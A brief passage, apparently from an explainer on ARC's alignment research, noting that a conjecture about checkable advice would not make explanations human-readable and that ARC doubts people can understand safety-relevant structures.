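The conjecture would not make explanations readable either, because the advice only has to pass a program's check. ARC considers it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.
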